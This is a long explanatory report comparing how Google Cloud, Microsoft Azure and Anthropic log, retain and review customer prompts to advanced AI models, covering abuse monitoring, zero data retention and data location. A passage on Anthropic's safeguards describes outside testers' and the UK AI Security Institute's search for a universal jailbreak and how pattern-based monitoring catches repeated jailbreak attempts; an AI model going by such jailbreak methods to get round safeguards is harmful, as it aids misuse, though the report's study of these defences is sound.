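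Customers accept the addendum once for each project, the subdivision of Google Cloud in which they run an application. They do this in Model Garden, Google's catalogue of models, before enabling the project's first Advanced AI model. The person who accepts must confirm they have authority to bind the organisation.

Google's software checks only for the "aiplatform.consents.update" permission, which comes with the platform's administrator role. An engineer with that role could accept the addendum before the legal department had read it. To prevent this, Google Cloud suggests withholding the permission from most staff or blocking the Advanced AI models in Model Garden.

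Acceptance lasts as long as the project exists, although the customer can stop using Advanced AI at any time. If the insurer accepts the addendum to use Claude Fable, that acceptance also covers GPT Astra in the same project.

It can even affect a model that the project already uses, because Google may add any generally available feature to the Advanced AI list after giving 30 days' notice. A company that wants to limit the effect can run Advanced AI in a separate project from its other applications.

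The addendum allows Google Cloud to look for breaches of its acceptable use policy, its list of prohibited AI uses and "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". Google's service terms restrict generative AI in products aimed at under-18s and for clinical purposes. On this wording, Google could search the logs for an unauthorised medical application as well as for an attempted cyberattack. For Claude, Google also uses its monitoring to check that customers comply with Anthropic's terms.

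These rules also apply to customers who buy through a reseller. If a customer has not accepted Google's own terms, the reseller must put equivalent obligations in its contract with that customer and give Google the right to enforce them directly.

### Asking for zero retention on OpenAI's models

Customers can ask to have OpenAI's flagship models without the 30-day log. Google hosts the models and keeps the log, but OpenAI decides whether a customer may do without it. As of 29 November, Google Cloud described the process as follows:

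1. The customer gives its Google Cloud account team the ID and number of each project that needs ZDR.
2. The account team sends the request to OpenAI, which reviews it.
3. If OpenAI approves, Google changes the setting for the approved projects. The change reaches all the servers that run the models within 24 hours.
4. The customer opens an enabled OpenAI model in Model Garden from the approved project and looks for a banner that reads "Zero Data Retention active".

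Once the setting is active, Google stops keeping an abuse log for the project, and the project no longer needs to have accepted the addendum. Google still records operational and billing data, such as token counts.

Google doesn't publish OpenAI's criteria or say how long the review takes. It also doesn't promise to delete what it logged before the approval, so a customer should assume that earlier prompts will remain for up to 30 days. Google doesn't say whether the banner can appear before every server has the new setting, so a cautious customer would wait for both the banner and the end of the 24 hours before sending confidential material.

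Approval applies to individual projects. If the insurer gets ZDR for its claims assistant and another team later uses GPT Astra in a new project, Google will log that team's traffic by default. The insurer needs to include every relevant project in its request and add new ones as it creates them.

This procedure is recent. In the 30 October version of its ZDR guide, Google Cloud told customers only that ZDR might be impossible with some Advanced AI features and that they should ask their account team. Some customers may have obtained exemptions that way before Google published the steps.

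Google also states that other developers may offer ZDR for particular models, subject to the developer's approval. Anthropic has told some organisations that they are eligible to use Claude Fable with ZDR. Google has not published equivalent steps for Claude, so its customers have to start with their account team.

### How the rules changed between 2025 and 2026

Earlier versions of Google's published rules show that it has tightened them for customers on the online terms. On 28 August 2025, Google Cloud limited storage of suspicious prompts to 30 days. By 25 August 2026, it had raised the limit to 90 days. It gave no reason for the increase in the rules.

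Google also narrowed the group of exempt customers. In August 2025, a company on the online terms was exempt if it paid Google by invoice. A year later, automatic exemption depended only on the contract, so such a company lost it unless it signed a Cloud Master Agreement.

In August 2026 such a company could still ask to opt out through a Google Cloud form. If Google approved the request, it would store no prompts from the customer's account. By 23 November both the form and the description of the opt-out were gone. Google may still grant exceptions privately, but customers on the online terms no longer have a published way to request one for ordinary Gemini models.

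Google did not say what would happen to exemptions it had already approved. A customer that used the form should ask Google to confirm in writing that its exemption is still valid, especially if the customer has told its own clients or regulators that Google stores no prompts.

By contrast, Google shortened the storage limit for Advanced AI. Under the 27 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, it could keep prompts and outputs for up to 60 days. The July version reduced this to 30 days and added the exception for written agreements, which gives exemptions such as ZDR a clear basis in the contract. Google doesn't say in the addendum whether the shorter limit applies to customers who accepted the May version, but its current monitoring rules set a 30-day limit for all Advanced AI.

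The number of models under full logging grew at the same time. The Advanced AI list contained only Claude models in August, but by November it also included four OpenAI families. A compliance officer who last read the rules in August would have missed these additions, the new Frontier Models rules and the loss of the opt-out form.

### Where Google stores the logs

Google's published rules contradict each other on where it stores logs from OpenAI's flagship models when a customer has selected a European region. In its monitoring rules of 23 November, Google Cloud promised to store Advanced AI logs in the region or group of regions the customer selected for the project. In its ZDR guide of 29 November, Google Cloud stated that logs from these OpenAI models go by default to Google-owned storage in its US multi-region, a group of data centres in the United States.

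The evidence favours storage in the United States for logs from OpenAI's models. The statement about US storage concerns those models specifically, and Google added it after 30 October. The promise about the customer's region was worded the same way in August, when the Advanced AI list contained only Claude models. Google probably left it unchanged when it added OpenAI's models. The promise may still be accurate for Claude, since Google has published no different location for Claude's logs.

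This reading may conflict with Google's existing obligations about data location, which the addendum does not limit. In its July service terms, Google Cloud promised to keep data in the location the customer chooses, but only for services on a separate list. If that list includes OpenAI's models, storing a European customer's logs in the United States would appear to break the promise.

A European customer should therefore check the list and ask Google for a written answer before sending personal data to GPT Astra. With ZDR, the location of the abuse log would no longer be a problem, but ZDR would not guarantee that Google processes the request in Europe.

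### Whether Anthropic receives the logs

The second contradiction is between Google's and Anthropic's statements about Claude. On 23 November, Google Cloud still said that customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must allow their prompts and responses to be shared with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that data retained from its Covered Models through Google's platform "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). It made the same promise to people who use Claude Code, its programming tool, through Google.

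Google's statement has the later date, but Google Cloud was already using almost the same sentence in August. By November only the model's name had changed, to "Anthropic Anthropic's Claude Fable 5", which looks like an automatic replacement. Google still named only the two models from June and did not extend the sharing requirement to later versions.

Anthropic's statement seems more up to date. It mentions Fable 5.1, which came out in September, and says that data retained on Bedrock stays in AWS. That matches the rules AWS adopted in the autumn, after it stopped requiring customers to share Fable traffic with Anthropic. Anthropic also imposed the sharing requirement, so it should know whether the requirement still applies.

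The better reading is therefore that Google keeps the stored copy, though Anthropic may still have access to it. In August, Google stated that it alone ran investigative tools over Advanced AI logs, but by November its statement also named "Model Providers". Anthropic's software may be able to examine the logs inside Google Cloud without sending a copy to Anthropic. That would fit both Anthropic's promise about where the data stays and Google's description of who analyses it.

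However, Google still publishes its sharing condition for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a customer that enables sharing may be permitting more than Anthropic currently does. A company that cannot allow Anthropic to receive its content should avoid those two models until Google removes the condition or confirms in writing that it no longer applies. For Fable 5.1 and later, the company should ask what Anthropic's tools can read and what results they send back.

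## Azure OpenAI: Microsoft stores and reviews, and OpenAI is kept out

Microsoft states in its data-handling rules of 1 May 2026 that Azure OpenAI prompts and outputs "are NOT available to OpenAI", whereas Google has left some doubt about whether a model's developer can examine customers' logs. Microsoft hosts the models, runs the monitoring, employs the reviewers and decides which customers get an exemption.

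These rules apply to Azure Direct Models, which Microsoft hosts and sells itself. They don't apply to Claude, although customers deploy it from the same Foundry catalogue and pay for it on the same Azure bill. Anthropic processes Claude's data, so it may store a company's Claude traffic even if that company is exempt from Microsoft's monitoring.

### From the filter to a human reviewer

Microsoft's classifiers check every prompt and output for harmful text or images and assign a severity level to what they find. Under Microsoft's eligibility rules as of June 2026, any customer can change the severity at which the content filter acts, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off, even partly.

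The classifiers' results also feed a system that looks for patterns in each customer's use. It scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. In the April 2026 version of its abuse-monitoring rules, Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) as an example of deliberate behaviour.

If a policyholder describes a bloody car crash to the insurer's claims assistant, the classifier may mark the message as violent, but one such message should add little to the score. If another user sends 40 reworded requests for malware in one night, the volume and the repetition should both raise the score. Microsoft doesn't publish the formula or the score at which a review begins.

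When the system finds signs of abuse, a language model may review a sample of the customer's traffic, to check the earlier analysis and help Microsoft decide what to do. Microsoft doesn't use the sample to train that model, and it doesn't disclose how much of a customer's flagged traffic the sample includes.

A Microsoft employee may review a complicated case when the language model's confidence in its finding is too low. The employee follows set guidelines to confirm or correct the finding. Employees may also review content, including fairly simple cases, when the automated system is unavailable.

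If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer. The email may be the insurer's first sign that someone has stolen its access key. The insurer would usually have a chance to explain what happened, or to block the user and add a safeguard against a repeat. Microsoft may not offer a chance to explain if the abuse is severe or recurring, and it may suspend or end access if the customer doesn't fix the problem.

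### What Microsoft stores, and for how long

Microsoft separates the data in its abuse-monitoring store by resource, the part of an Azure account that contains a customer's deployed models and their security and billing settings. Every request includes the resource's ID. Microsoft calls the separation "logical", which usually means that software keeps customers' records apart even if the records are on the same hardware.

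Microsoft keeps a separate store in each geography where it offers the model, and it stores a customer's content in the geography of their resource. A geography is a broad area that can contain several of Azure's data-centre regions. This applies even to a "Global" deployment, which lets Azure process a request wherever it hosts the model. If the insurer's resource is in Germany, a data centre in the United States may process a policyholder's question, but any copy for abuse monitoring stays in the resource's geography. On Bedrock, AWS stores retained content in the Region that processed the request.

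Microsoft no longer gives a retention period in these rules. In June 2024 it stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. By February 2025 it had removed the sentence stating that limit. Simon (2025) found the limit in an archived copy from September 2024 and asked on Microsoft's public forum, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, whether it still applied. Vikram Singh, a Microsoft employee, replied that the service still kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days.

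The 30-day figure is still missing from the May 2026 rules. A September 2026 guide for life-sciences companies by IntuitionLabs, a vendor, still gave 30 days as the default limit. That is the best estimate available, but it rests on a forum reply and this guide, neither of which binds Microsoft. A company that must tell its regulator the retention period should get it from Microsoft in writing.

Singh's reply is weaker evidence about how much content Microsoft stores, because he described the store in much the same terms as the 2024 rule and did not mention sampling. Microsoft had revised its rules on 18 November 2024 to describe the new review by AI models, and may have removed the 30-day sentence then.

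Microsoft's newer descriptions suggest that it now stores much less than all customer traffic. According to a post on Microsoft's community blog, the system may capture a sample when its algorithms flag possible violations, and the data selected for human review goes into the store. The May 2026 rules are consistent with this, but they don't rule out a larger store. They restrict which items a reviewer can open, which would also make sense if the store held unflagged traffic. A customer that needs to know can ask Microsoft whether it writes any content to the store before the system flags it.

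Azure customers can delete the data that features such as file uploads store, and they can usually encrypt it with their own keys. Microsoft's May rules include neither option for the abuse-monitoring store.

### Who can open the store

Only authorised Microsoft employees can read stored content. They must use a Secure Access Workstation, a locked-down computer for sensitive work, and get a team manager's approval for temporary access.

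Reviewers can access an item if the system has flagged it or if it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern of use. Under the second condition, an employee may read a prompt that, in isolation, no classifier would flag. For example, a reviewer may need to see a harmless question about a company's office hours to understand a series of requests about breaking into that company's building.

Microsoft doesn't promise in these rules to tell customers when an employee has read their content, so an Azure customer might learn of a review only if Microsoft confirms the abuse and sends an email. Google offers customers a record of employee access to some of its abuse logs through Access Transparency.

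For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there. This rule doesn't cover the United Kingdom or Switzerland. A London insurer with an Azure resource in the UK would have its content stored in the UK, but its reviewers could be elsewhere.

The EEA rule and the storage rule don't control where the model runs. A European customer that also wants processing to stay in Europe needs a standard deployment in a European region or a European "DataZone" deployment, which keeps processing within European Union countries. Some models have neither option. In September 2026, Microsoft listed only Global and US Data Zone deployments for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model on the platform.

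### Why OpenAI doesn't receive the content

Microsoft explains that it runs the models in its own Azure environment, where they don't interact with any service OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Microsoft's security blog describes a hosted model as ordinary software in an Azure virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated by a larger one. Customers reach the model through an interface Microsoft controls, so OpenAI would need access from Microsoft to see what they type.

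The models also don't retain prompts or outputs after answering. Microsoft said in April 2026 that it developed the filters and abuse-detection models it uses with them. It can therefore look for misuse without asking OpenAI to examine the text.

Microsoft makes the same promise about training data and about embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and help software search it. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on old claims, OpenAI receives neither the claims nor the resulting model. Model developers also can't use any of this data to improve their products.

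The promise doesn't mention classifier scores or counts of flagged requests, so Microsoft could tell OpenAI how many malware requests users attempted each month without breaking the promise. The May rules don't specify whether Microsoft does this.

OpenAI has a say in which customers get zero data retention (ZDR) for its models on Google and AWS. On Azure, customers apply to Microsoft, and the published rules give OpenAI no role in the decision.

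### Applying for modified abuse monitoring

Microsoft's exemption, modified abuse monitoring, is open to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. They must also meet requirements that Microsoft doesn't list in its June 2026 eligibility rules. A small business without an account team would probably need to qualify through a programme.

The rules were narrower in November 2024. According to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only customers and partners working with an account team could apply for the exemption. Microsoft granted it only for certain uses, and applicants had to attest to a specific use. The June 2026 rules no longer mention restrictions on use, though "additional requirements" could include them.

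The exact declarations an applicant must make are in Microsoft's application form, but the published grounds for applying are fairly broad. A customer can apply if it handles highly sensitive or confidential data, or if it concludes that it doesn't want Microsoft to store and read its content or has no right to allow it. The insurer could argue that its policyholders never agreed to let a Microsoft employee read their medical claims.

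In *Enable Zero Data Retention*, a March post on Microsoft's forum, Sindham (2026) asked how to stop all prompt logging and human review. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari, a moderator on Microsoft's external staff, replied that the customer must submit a formal request with a business justification. The request should describe the use, the sensitivity of the data and any compliance requirements. Applicants typically need an Enterprise Agreement or a Microsoft Customer Agreement, although Microsoft may make exceptions.

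Rajeswari also wrote that Microsoft grants approval for each resource. In its May rules, Microsoft instead uses the term "approved Azure subscription", as Singh did in 2025. A subscription can contain many resources. The formal rules deserve more weight than a forum reply, but the insurer should still check each resource, including those it creates after the approval.

### What stops and what continues

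Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops storing the customer's content for abuse monitoring, which also ends the human review that depends on that storage. The customer doesn't need to change its software.

Automated review can continue in real time. The content filter also stays on, because a customer has to apply separately to turn it off. If the claims assistant receives a request for malware, the filter can still block the request and the system can still count it towards a pattern of abuse.

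Microsoft warns exempt customers that detection may be less accurate without human review. Employees normally handle the cases where the language model is least reliable, and exempt customers lose that check. Without it, Microsoft might miss a careful attacker or mistake an insurer's questions about arson claims for an interest in starting fires.

Microsoft advises these customers to be ready to answer a notice of possible abuse to avoid an interruption. A customer can answer more easily if it has its own record of the traffic, because Microsoft won't have a stored copy to check. Azure's default logs omit content, so the insurer would have to set up a gateway or application log before it receives a notice.

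If automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. If the customer refuses, Microsoft may slow its service or suspend its account. A company should plan for such a request before promising its clients that no outsider will read their data.

The exemption doesn't affect content that other features store. For example, the Responses API can keep a conversation's history, and the stored completions feature saves prompts and outputs so that a customer can use them as training examples. This data stays in the customer's resource until the customer deletes it. A company that wants no stored content has to avoid such features or clear their data regularly, and also check its own application logs.

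In January 2026, Microsoft's supplemental terms allowed its employees to review flagged data from preview AI services unless a service's documentation or specific terms ruled this out. Under the May rules, Azure Direct Models in preview may also have different abuse-monitoring practices. The insurer shouldn't assume its exemption covers a preview model until Microsoft confirms it.

### Checking "ContentLogging"

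Customers can confirm the exemption in the Azure portal. An administrator opens the overview page of the Foundry resource, selects "JSON View" and looks through the list of capabilities. If Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring, the list contains this entry:

"name": "ContentLogging", "value": "false"

The ContentLogging entry appears only when storage is off, so a resource without the exemption has no entry. A compliance script should therefore report any resource where the value "false" is missing, because a search for "true" would never find a problem. Customers can run the same check on hundreds of resources with Azure's command-line tool. IntuitionLabs reported that it checked this screen on a live system while preparing its September guide.

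The value confirms only one setting. It does not cover the automated review that continues or the data that optional features store. It is also separate from the diagnostic logs that a customer keeps, despite the similar name.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra has stricter terms

Microsoft warns that "some advanced models" may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. Its abuse-monitoring rules didn't include this warning in July 2025 but did by 9 April 2026, and the eligibility rules of 11 June also include it. Microsoft doesn't name the models or describe the criteria in either set of rules.

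GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Google logs all Astra traffic by default, even for customers whose contracts exempt them from logging on ordinary Gemini models.

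However, Microsoft hasn't publicly linked its warning to Astra. In the original 3 September version of *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Microsoft offered the model only through its Limited Access Program. According to the 14 September revision, the model is generally available to all Foundry customers. Both versions describe security controls, but neither mentions an exemption from abuse monitoring or a special storage rule. Limiting who could use the model at launch is separate from deciding whether a user can avoid human review.

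Stricter terms for Astra are therefore plausible but unproven. The warning was in place by April and Astra didn't reach Azure until September, so Microsoft may have written it for other models. A customer with an existing exemption should ask whether it covers Astra before sending confidential material. The ContentLogging entry may not show this, because it is a property of the resource, which can contain several models.

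### Claude on the same platform

Microsoft said in May 2026 that its service is the data processor for most other companies' models in Foundry, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. Claude is an exception. Customers accept Anthropic's terms when they buy it, and Anthropic is the processor of their prompts and outputs, according to Microsoft's April 2026 privacy rules for Claude.

Microsoft still provides the endpoint and handles billing. It gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and purchase information, including how much the customer uses. Anthropic can therefore identify the company behind an account as well as process its content.

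Customers can run some Claude models on either Azure's infrastructure ("Hosted on Azure") or Anthropic's ("Hosted on Anthropic"), according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (version of 26 November 2026). Anthropic operates the service under both options. If a model supports both, Foundry defaults to Azure. The Azure option includes only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so customers who want Claude Fable or Mythos have to use Anthropic's infrastructure.

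With the Azure option, Anthropic stores the content it retains on Azure, including anything its safety systems have flagged, which its own reviewers can still read. It stores classifier scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems outside Azure.

In July, InfoQ (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that content flagged for Anthropic's review could leave Azure even under the Azure option. Anthropic's November statement differs, and it is the better guide because it is newer and more specific about storage. The statement doesn't cover where reviewers are located or whether the text appears on a screen outside Azure, which a customer with strict location rules would also need to know.

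European customers also had no European data zone for Claude in July, and in November Anthropic still offered only global processing or a zone in the United States. InfoQ quoted a Reddit commenter whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Anthropic's models on Foundry because of the arrangement. This is a single anonymous report. The bank would have had more options with OpenAI models that support European deployment. Astra also had no European data zone, although Microsoft would at least have kept the abuse-monitoring store in the geography of the bank's resource.

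### Anthropic's retention settings on Azure

Microsoft's exemption doesn't affect what Anthropic keeps, so customers have to arrange ZDR for Claude with Anthropic. Microsoft has made the two arrangements easy to confuse. When it announced Claude's general availability, it offered ZDR for sensitive work and linked that offer to its privacy rules for Azure OpenAI. The linked page gives instructions for modified abuse monitoring and the ContentLogging check, neither of which applies to Claude.

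Microsoft also wrote that under ZDR, Anthropic doesn't retain prompts and outputs after the call is complete. But according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* (version of 4 December 2026), Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. Microsoft's own exemption, by contrast, stops storage for abuse monitoring even when automated review finds a problem.

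It is less clear whether Anthropic stores content from customers without ZDR. In a December guide, it stated that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except from its Covered Models, which include every version of Fable and Mythos so far. But in the same guide it calls 30-day retention its "standard" setting. When Anthropic introduced the Covered Models rule in 2026, it told customers without ZDR that nothing would change for them, which suggests that it was already keeping their content for 30 days. A customer that can't accept storage is safer getting ZDR in writing than relying on the default.

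Anthropic sets retention per Azure subscription and requires 30 days for Covered Models, so a customer with ZDR needs a separate subscription to use them. In June Anthropic said that ZDR was unavailable in any Azure subscription with access to a Covered Model. If the insurer uses Claude Opus 5.5 with ZDR for its claims assistant and another team wants Fable 5.2, it should put Fable in a second subscription, because adding it to the first could end ZDR for the claims assistant.

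The insurer should also confirm that Anthropic still offers ZDR on Foundry. Anthropic's December guide covers Foundry in general, but Foundry isn't on the list of services included in Anthropic's older form of ZDR, now called "Legacy ZDR". The omission may be an oversight, because Anthropic's earlier instructions refer to Foundry customers who already have ZDR.

In December Anthropic listed both hosting options as eligible for HIPAA, the US law that protects patient records. A health-care customer needs an agreement with Anthropic on handling those records and has to ask Anthropic to enable the HIPAA configuration on the customer's Azure subscription. The configuration adds safeguards such as encryption and audit logs but doesn't require Anthropic to delete content immediately, so a hospital could meet the legal requirement and still break its own policy against stored prompts.

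The Azure option incidentally helps customers avoid storage because it rejects requests that use Anthropic's Files API or code execution tool, both of which keep data. With zero data retention on other Anthropic services, a programmer can use such features without seeing an error, and Anthropic stores the data those features handle under separate rules.

The table compares the published rules for three choices on Foundry.

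| | Azure OpenAI models | Claude Opus 5.5, hosted on Azure | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processor | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Where the model runs | Azure | Azure | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Content stored by default | Apparently a sample for human review | Flagged content; unclear for the rest | All prompts and outputs |
| Storage period | Probably up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged |
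| Who may read flagged content | Microsoft employees | Anthropic's reviewers | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Main exemption | Modified abuse monitoring, from Microsoft | ZDR, from Anthropic, except for flagged content | No ZDR unless Anthropic authorises it |

The insurer might have Microsoft's exemption and run an OpenAI model and Claude Opus 5.5 in the same resource. A policyholder then sends the same threatening message to both. Microsoft's software may detect the threat, but Microsoft won't store the message for abuse monitoring or show it to an employee. If Anthropic's system flags the message sent to Claude, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and have a reviewer read it. The administrator would see "ContentLogging: false" on the resource in both cases.

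## Anthropic's case for keeping traffic from its most capable models

Anthropic applies the retention rule for its Covered Models on every platform that offers them. A company with both Microsoft's exemption and a Google Cloud Master Agreement must therefore still accept storage of everything it sends to Claude Fable. The 24 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* states, "These policies follow the model." By then, there were six Covered Models.

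| Date of designation | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

In the June and August pairs, both names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards.

By default, the rule requires prompts and outputs to be stored for at least 30 days, then deleted automatically. AWS keeps this data on Bedrock, Google apparently keeps it on its own platform, and Anthropic keeps it for customers who buy directly or through Microsoft.

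The rule affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, warned them that using one of these models would void their ZDR agreements for traffic to that model. The rule changed nothing for Anthropic's consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

Anthropic offered no exception in the 9 June version of *Covered Models*. By 24 November it was offering temporary ZDR to eligible customers that use Fable for internal business applications, until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic can withdraw this option.

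Anthropic designates a model when its abilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and would make misuse more dangerous. It doesn't publish a qualifying score, and general ability alone doesn't predict which models it designates. Claude Opus 5 is not designated, but in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* it scored 26.9% on a test of business workflows, against 17.1% for Fable 5. Fable 5's score somewhat understates its ability, because it got zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened. Still, customers can't tell from such benchmarks which future models the rule will cover.

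### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic first made its case in its launch post of 9 June. It gave a fuller version on 1 September in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Together they amount to this argument:

1. Some misuse shows only when someone compares many requests.
2. The most capable models make such misuse more harmful.
3. Safeguards that check each request separately will miss some of it.
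4. Someone therefore has to keep the traffic long enough to compare it.

Anthropic gives examples of misuse that spans many requests, including state-sponsored espionage, extortion with stolen data and repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It also reports misuse by people who stole a business customer's credentials. Someone who stole the access key for the insurer's claims assistant might use it each night for help breaking into a network. Each request might pass for routine technical work on its own, but it would stand out against weeks of questions about burst pipes and damaged cars.

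This is plausible, but Anthropic did not say in September how many such cases it had found or how many it would have missed without stored traffic.

The evidence for greater harm comes largely from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that these models excel at finding and exploiting software flaws and can carry out several stages of a cyberattack. They also outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. These results explain why Anthropic stores traffic from Fable and not from Opus 4.8, but they don't show that storing it would catch the misuse.

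Anthropic concedes that its real-time safeguards can fail. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To do that, it needs to be able to look back at what users sent.

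The argument supports storing traffic for some length of time, but not for any particular number of days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic wrote only of "a meaningful period of time". With any limit, earlier requests may be deleted before related ones arrive. If someone sends five related requests 12 days apart, for example, a 30-day store contains only the last three when the fifth arrives. A longer period would retain more of them, but also more confidential material.

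In July, Anthropic referred readers of its retention policy to a technical white paper on the threats the policy was meant to address. It had removed that reference by 23 October, so customers who want a fuller justification may have to ask for it.

### Whether Anthropic needs to hold the copy

None of the four steps requires Anthropic to hold the stored copy. A host or a customer could keep the same text for the same 30 days and run the same software on it. In *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, Popular AI (2026) treated whether a copy must exist and where it is stored as separate questions. Anthropic's premises mostly concern the first.

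The best reason for the developer to store traffic is that an attacker can split a project between accounts on Bedrock, Google and Azure. No single host would see all of it, but a developer with copies from all three might. Anthropic says that it needs to compare traffic "across time and accounts", but it doesn't argue that it must pool traffic from different clouds. Since the autumn AWS has held the Bedrock copy and done the human review itself, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider a single pool essential.

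Anthropic also wants stored data to help it reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its classifiers block. It builds those classifiers, so examples of their mistakes are clearly useful to it. But this is a reason to see some of the blocked requests, which customers could choose to send in, and it doesn't justify keeping a month of everyone's ordinary traffic.

The temporary ZDR option also shows that Anthropic can tolerate some use of Fable without storing the traffic. Anthropic limits the option to eligible organisations' internal applications, where most users are known employees. That lowers the risk of deliberate misuse, but someone using an employee's stolen credentials would get the same exemption. Anthropic apparently accepted that risk for a few months rather than keep these customers waiting for EFS.

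### Safeguards for the data Anthropic holds

When Anthropic holds the data, none of its staff can read the conversations by default, according to the October version of its policy. Access is possible only through a controlled route, for example when automated systems flag something as potentially harmful. A small set of approved reviewers can then read it. Anthropic records each access in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers cannot suppress.

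This log should deter a curious employee, but it doesn't by itself notify customers when someone has read their content. Eligible organisations can receive access transparency logs, which show them when this happens, and can encrypt the data with their own keys. Other customers have to rely on Anthropic to check its own log.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Covered Models* describes the first exception as data "subject to a safety investigation". The two descriptions could produce different results, because a classifier can flag a harmless message that nobody investigates. In December, Anthropic put the retention limit for flagged content at two years.

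In June Anthropic also promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. Its idea of safety is fairly broad and includes stopping distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic is concerned that competitors could release the copied abilities without safeguards, but preventing distillation also protects its business.

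### Duties of confidentiality

Lawyers, doctors and bankers have a duty to limit who sees their clients' information, even when the reader is looking for hackers. If an outside reviewer reads a law firm's privileged advice, deleting the text a month later doesn't undo the disclosure. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) urged people in those professions to consider the policy before processing another sensitive document with Fable.

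Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, went further, writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. That claim is too broad because the GDPR concerns personal data and allows storage if a company has a lawful basis and meets the law's other conditions. A European insurer may therefore be able to use Fable legally, but only after extra legal work, and it might still decide that its policyholders' medical details shouldn't be in the log.

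A more basic objection is that handing over information for one purpose doesn't permit the recipient to keep it for another. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, security specialist Donald McFarlane, a board member at Xcape, compared the relationship to bailment, the legal duty of someone who looks after another person's property. Anthropic can answer that a business agrees to the storage when it chooses a Covered Model, although the business's own clients may never have agreed to it.

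Anthropic largely accepted the objection about reviewers. It wrote in September that many regulated customers need their own staff to do the reviews, because they already have the necessary training and clearance, and it designed EFS to allow this.

Organisations handling US health data can use Covered Models in certain configurations if they have signed a Business Associate Agreement, the US contract for handling patient records. The configurations Anthropic lists are its HIPAA-ready API, chat on its HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans, and, on the same plans, the local modes of Claude Code and Cowork, its assistant for office work. The 30-day rule still applies, so ZDR isn't available for Claude Code in that case.

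### Trade secrets and stolen data

Technology companies worry about losing their own secrets as well as their clients'. A coding assistant may read much of a company's software in a day, and all of that text would go into the log. In lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a June thread on the forum Hacker News, one commenter argued that the best protection against a breach is to store as little as possible. Customers who had relied only on AWS's security would now depend on Anthropic's too.

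Several large companies acted on such concerns. According to Global Security Mag, Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own models for proprietary projects. Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. Palantir pressed for an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer the latest model through its products. Microsoft also restricted internal use, according to Willing.

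Anthropic answers the complaints with the safeguards above, including its promise not to train on the data. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, thought the complaints excessive. He argued that companies already keep logs of their email and databases for security, and that those with material too sensitive for any log can run a downloadable model on their own machines. Strand is right that logging is normal, but a company usually decides for itself who keeps its email logs, whereas Anthropic made that decision for Fable in June.

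### Another vendor to approve

Some businesses had no objection in principle but faced months of work before they could use the model. Before sending customer records to a new supplier, a bank has to revise its contracts, and it may also have to notify its customers and check that the supplier's storage and audit arrangements meet its internal rules. A bank that already had ZDR would do all this and end up with less privacy than before.

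A company also has to consider whether its suppliers use Fable. Forrester warned that any software supplier could start using the model before its customers had assessed it. An insurer might ban Fable internally and later find that the company translating its claims letters had switched to it. To prevent this, the insurer would have to write rules about such models into its supplier contracts.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that approving another "trusted data vendor" was a lot of work. It gave this as its reason for letting customers store the data in cloud accounts they already use, an option it had not offered in June.

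### Customers who chose a cloud to keep their content inside it

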